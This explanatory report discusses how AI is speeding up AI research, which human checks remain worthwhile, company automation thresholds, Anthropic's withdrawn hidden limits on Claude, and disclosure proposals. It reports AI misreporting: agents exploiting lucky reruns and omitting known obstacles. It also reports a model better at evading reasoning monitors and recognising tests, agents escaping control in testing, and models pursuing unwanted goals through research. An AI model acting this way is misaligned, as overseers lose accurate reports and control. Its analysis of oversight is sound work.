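METR's estimate immediately affected the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group considers this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

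In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up AI development to 1.7 times its old pace. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that pace by November.

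Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of forecasting when AI will become a superhuman researcher. If the recent pace continues without accelerating further, this happens between July and the end of 2027. Extending the growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity gives the middle of 2028. Anthropic has also begun to publish how much of its research AI performs, which is one of three indicators it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Extending its chart of automation levels gives late 2027. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to show a modest 1.2 times speedup in May.

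These methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures about itself. If a model gave an outcome less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong, but keeping only the matching runs attributes the whole mismatch to the model. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly, may have made errors and reached no firm conclusion about why their model had failed.

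Extrapolating from self-reports is especially risky. In August, the group's favourite method was to subtract 1 from the uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) and estimate how often the remainder doubles. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The part above 1 rose from 0.3 to 1.0, so it doubled about every seven months. Continuing that trend gives 4.3 times in March 2027, but the respondents themselves forecast 2.5. They may have failed to imagine exponential growth, but two or three data points are too few to show that growth is exponential.

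Ramez Naam doubts the trends themselves. Anthropic reports that the length of software tasks AI can reliably complete has recently doubled about every four months, from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of this measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

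Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant gap would matter fairly little for forecasting the pace, since both lines could still rise equally fast. The growing gap reflects the weakness of METR's measure, which covers tasks with clear instructions and clear results. This doesn't refute METR, because AI could double the pace of research while working in pieces of about an hour that people join together. But full automation in 2027 becomes harder to believe, since nobody would be left to join the pieces.

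Several experts at CSET's workshop expected progress to level off as AI took over more of the research. The formulas above show how that could happen without AI getting worse. As AI speeds up some steps, the slow ones take up a larger share of the total time, and each discovery can make the next one harder. But some sceptics have had to revise their estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's central estimate is well above that.

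## Which decisions and checks stay with people

A slow step that people still do may be the one that catches a serious mistake, but a company in a hurry has good reason to remove it once AI has sped up the rest of the work. If AI cuts a model's development from twelve weeks to three, a one-week release decision rises from about 8% of the total time to 25%.

A rough calculation shows when a human check is worth keeping. Let *p* be the share of items with a serious fault and *L* the loss each fault causes. Let *m* be the share of faults that an automated check misses, and *h* the share that still get through when a person checks as well. The person's check is worth its cost if:

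cost of the check < p(m − h)L

Suppose 2% of code changes have a serious fault, the automated check misses half of these faults, and adding a human reviewer reduces the share missed to 30%. The reviewer then saves, on average, 0.4% of the cost of a serious fault per change. If a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, it costs $75, so it is worthwhile only if a fault would cost more than $18,750. A mistake in an internal chart costs far less than that, but a mistake in the software that monitors a company's agents could cost far more.

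### The steps people still control

People give up the most control when they let an AI choose the goal, because every later check compares the work with that goal. If an agent decides to raise a contract model's average score when the customer cares about unusual clauses, the code, data and test results can all look fine even if the model handles those clauses badly. CSET puts setting the direction of research at the top of a ladder of research tasks, and in January 2026 it knew of no benchmark for that task.

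A company could test an agent's judgement by having agents and people each propose projects, running both sets, and asking graders to compare the results without knowing who proposed what. A good record would show that the agent can pick projects that succeed, but someone would still have to decide which successes are worth having, including how much accuracy to give up for privacy. There is a case for leaving that choice with people even if agents become the better researchers.

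Approving training data and reward rules is harder to keep as a human task because there is so much to approve. An employee of a leading AI company told CSET's workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments. Reading each one for an hour would take one person about 25 working weeks. If nobody reads them, a model may practise exploiting a badly written reward thousands of times before anyone who knows what the reward is for has checked it.

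Random samples can replace much of the reading. If a person reads about 60 of the thousand environments, chosen at random, and finds no serious faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% have serious faults. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need to read about 260. The developer can also plant known faults and count how many an automated inspector finds. Neither method would reveal a teacher model's hidden traits, which can pass to a student through text that looks harmless. People should therefore still approve the models that supply the data.

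The pressure on human checks is most obvious in code review. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers merge about 8 times as much code per day as they used to. If reading colleagues' code once took a tenth of an engineer's week, reading 8 times as much at the same speed would take four fifths of it. When people stop reading the code, more bugs get through, and fewer people understand it when it breaks.

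The best evidence for dropping human review would come from a trial that randomly assigns routine changes to human or automated review and counts later incidents. If one change in 1,000 normally causes an incident, the trial would need about 23,500 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, which a large company can manage. If the failure follows only one change in 100,000, the trial would need more than two million changes in each group. Trials can therefore justify automating the review of ordinary changes, but they provide very little evidence about rare disasters.

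People also have to decide what an experiment has shown. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval took advantage of lucky reruns and barely mentioned them, and this kind of problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that two new models were both more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If another agent uses such reports to plan the next training run, the plan will leave out those obstacles too.

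To justify automating this step, a developer could have people draw their own conclusions from the raw records of a random sample of experiments, then count how often those conclusions differ from the agent's. The agent shouldn't know which experiments are in the sample. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so good behaviour in an obvious test is fairly weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary work.

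Companies release few models, so deciding on releases takes little labour, and automating the decision would mostly save waiting time. It would also remove the last point at which a person can refuse before outsiders depend on the model. A company can't take back weights it has published. Better automated tests could justify a shorter review, but it is hard to see what would justify having none. Approving a model for internal use may matter just as much as approving its release. According to CSET, researchers often begin using new models before the public gets them, so before anyone has decided whether to release a model, it can already be helping to build its successor.

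### Does oversight slow research down?

Drexler argued in 2019 that companies can have both fast research and human oversight. He distinguished three roles for people. Participation, which is optional, means doing part of the work inside the research loop, where other steps may have to wait for it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing what the research produces. Monitoring means observing things like information flows, resource use and the abilities of finished components, so that people can intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so research can continue while people do them.

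Drexler also distinguished basic technology, such as algorithms and training methods, from applications. A new training method may not affect the world until someone builds a product with it, and he expected many products to go through repeated rounds of development with people heavily involved. Research could then move very fast while deployment stayed slow and careful.

In Prime Intellect's speedrun, people set the target and the rules for accepting a record, but they didn't have to approve each of the agents' about 10,000 runs. Requiring that approval would have made the project pointless without making it noticeably safer.

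But language models have made it harder to separate basic technology from applications. Claude is Anthropic's product and also writes most of the company's code. An agent that can change training software and use a company's computers can do damage before any release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development itself. Drexler's argument that research loops need not affect the world directly is much weaker if the research depends on capable agents with access to real systems.

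Monitoring also avoids delay only until it finds a problem, and the faster the research, the more work there may be to redo. Suppose people take two weeks to notice a faulty result. If agents complete one round of experiments a day, 14 later rounds may depend on that result, and at ten rounds a day, 140 may. The company then has to repeat that work or build on results it can't trust. Drexler explicitly left out of his discussion the kinds of misbehaviour to expect and the interventions needed.

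The most common worry is that AI will produce more work than people can check. CSET expects human oversight to decline as AI does more of the research, because fewer of the results will be ones people can follow and there will be less time to review them. Competition gives companies a reason to accept this even if they dislike it. According to OpenAI figures reproduced in Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in early July and about $600 in late August. Spending is only a loose measure of work, since a newer model may cost more to run, but researchers can't read four times as much as they did two months earlier.

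Drexler would say that people don't have to read everything. He expected AI systems to criticise and monitor other AI systems, and to learn to predict what people would approve of. When a system predicts that people would care about a decision but can't tell whether they would approve, it can ask them. That would use human attention far more efficiently than reading every change, provided the systems recognise the important cases. If the monitor misses the same cases as the model it watches, as judge models often do, neither will ask people about them.

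Drexler seems right that people needn't approve every experiment, but oversight still takes effort and resources. It needs little of either only if problems are rare, monitors catch them early and the company is willing to stop when monitors find one. Drexler partly recognised this, writing that faster improvement would increase the scope for bad choices.

### Faults that pass to the next model

An error in a model that builds other models can spread to those models and their users. AISI notes that the more of this work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. A model might write flawed training examples, set up a test that doesn't detect the flaw, and then recommend its successor based on that test.

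Testing every generation of models catches fewer inherited faults if the same test is used each time. If each generation's tests had an independent 50% chance of catching an inherited fault, only about 6% of such faults would survive four generations, but a fault that the test can't detect will survive however many times the test is repeated. A developer therefore needs some checks that no model in the series has written or influenced, such as old human-made tests, graders from outside the company and comparisons with an earlier model whose training people understood better.

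CSET's participants also discussed a more speculative danger, in which a model has goals its developers don't want and uses the research process to pursue them. Such goals might arise by accident in training, or a malicious person might insert them. Participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are. There is reason to have independent checks even if those scenarios never happen, because ordinary mistakes can also pass from one model to the next.

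### Company thresholds for faster progress

Some AI companies have set levels of research automation that should prompt extra precautions. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" with two conditions:

- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
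- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold applies well before AI can do all the research. METR had criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public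 wording was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to its own limit.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress that Anthropic had already met it. This is her own opinion, not METR's, and it is disputable because it depends on the choice of baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress, not the average. If Anthropic's normal pace was higher than in the slow stretch before October 2025, the recent pace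 may be only about 1.6 times as fast. A threshold that depends on a disputed baseline is hard to enforce, particularly when the company applying it also chooses the data.

Better tests of the models would help, as the existing ones are becoming too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, says that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models pass nearly everything in a test, it can't show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better.

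OpenAI instead rates each model's ability to improve AI. In its system card of 17 November 2026, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a public release that rating. The companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell short of High. OpenAI defined High in the April 2025 version of its safety framework as help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. A company can reach that level long before its overall progress doubles, because helping every researcher doesn't remove the other limits on research. The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds therefore can't be used to rank the two companies.

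OpenAI also says it has strengthened its internal safety and security, partly to guard against unauthorised behaviour by the models. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model is High, but doubts the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most. One reason for doubt is OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

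### Limits on using Claude to build models

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict what other developers could do with its models. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Willison quotes, announced measures to make Claude less effective at developing leading language models, including at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines, writing software for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can accelerate their own development.

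Users would not have known when the limits applied, whereas Claude's safeguards for risky requests in cybersecurity or biology were visible. Anthropic planned to make the answers worse by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or using a small set of extra weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Most people fine-tuning a small specialist model would probably never have noticed, but they couldn't have been sure their answers were unaffected. A developer who got bad advice about training would not have known whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer, and anyone measuring Claude's research ability could have underestimated it.

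The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that the policy would concentrate power, because Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He argued that a company that wants to slow self-improvement should instead bar itself from using the top model for such work and let others use it. Howard doesn't favour a slowdown himself. His rule wouldn't necessarily stop the most advanced models from improving, as he claimed it would by definition, because a close competitor with access to the top model could overtake it. His point about power is much stronger, since a limit that exempts the leading company tends to extend its lead.

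Willison reports that Anthropic walked back its policy of hidden limits after widespread outrage from researchers. The June system card also mentioned an older ban, in Anthropic's terms of service, on using Claude to develop competing models.

### What developers should measure and disclose

Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept the right checks only if they know how it uses AI. CSET found in January 2026 that the public depended almost entirely on patchy information that companies chose to release, and it proposed a list of things to track. It considered three both especially valuable and feasible to collect now:

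- the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people;
- the pace of progress in AI research, including how much less compute a given result now takes;
- the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

Other items that bear more directly on human control include how often people review AI's work or intervene in it, the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best released one. CSET also suggests comparing the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people. A rising share for AI would be a sign that managers trust its research judgement.

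The share of AI's work that people review is hard to interpret by itself. A fall from 100% to 20% could mean that automated checks have proved reliable or that people have given up trying to keep up. Companies could show which is the case by also publishing how often they later find serious faults in work that people reviewed and in work they didn't, for comparable tasks.

The quality of the evidence also matters. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, which the report did not include. But it found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended that the company also report measures that would give earlier warning.

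CSET describes a two-tier system in which companies give governments sensitive details and publish a more general account. The US government could ask for the information or use existing legal powers to require it. Workshop participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about making it compulsory. Some who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. CSET warns that strict legal requirements could give lawyers more say over what their companies share. It also suggests protecting employees who report dangerous but legal activity, as California's SB 53 does for AI companies, and making sure rules cover models used only inside a company.

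AISI prefers to develop good practice with companies first. It said in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements, though its work could later inform formal standards. In its November primer, AISI discusses what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public. It worries most there that progress could outpace efforts to measure abilities, assess risks and test safeguards. A company could show whether this is happening by reporting how long a full risk assessment takes and how long it waits before using each new model in research. If the assessment takes six weeks and internal use begins after two, the company will have used the model in research for four weeks before the assessment is finished.

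Outside inspection, like METR's at Anthropic, can reveal more than published figures. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say when Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. These rights are valuable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for that evidence.

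A dispute in California shows why some people want compulsory reporting. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had reported only 27 cases publicly. Two days later, Governor Newsom proposed mandatory safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on self-improving AI. None of these proposals had become law when the newsletter was published on 19 November.
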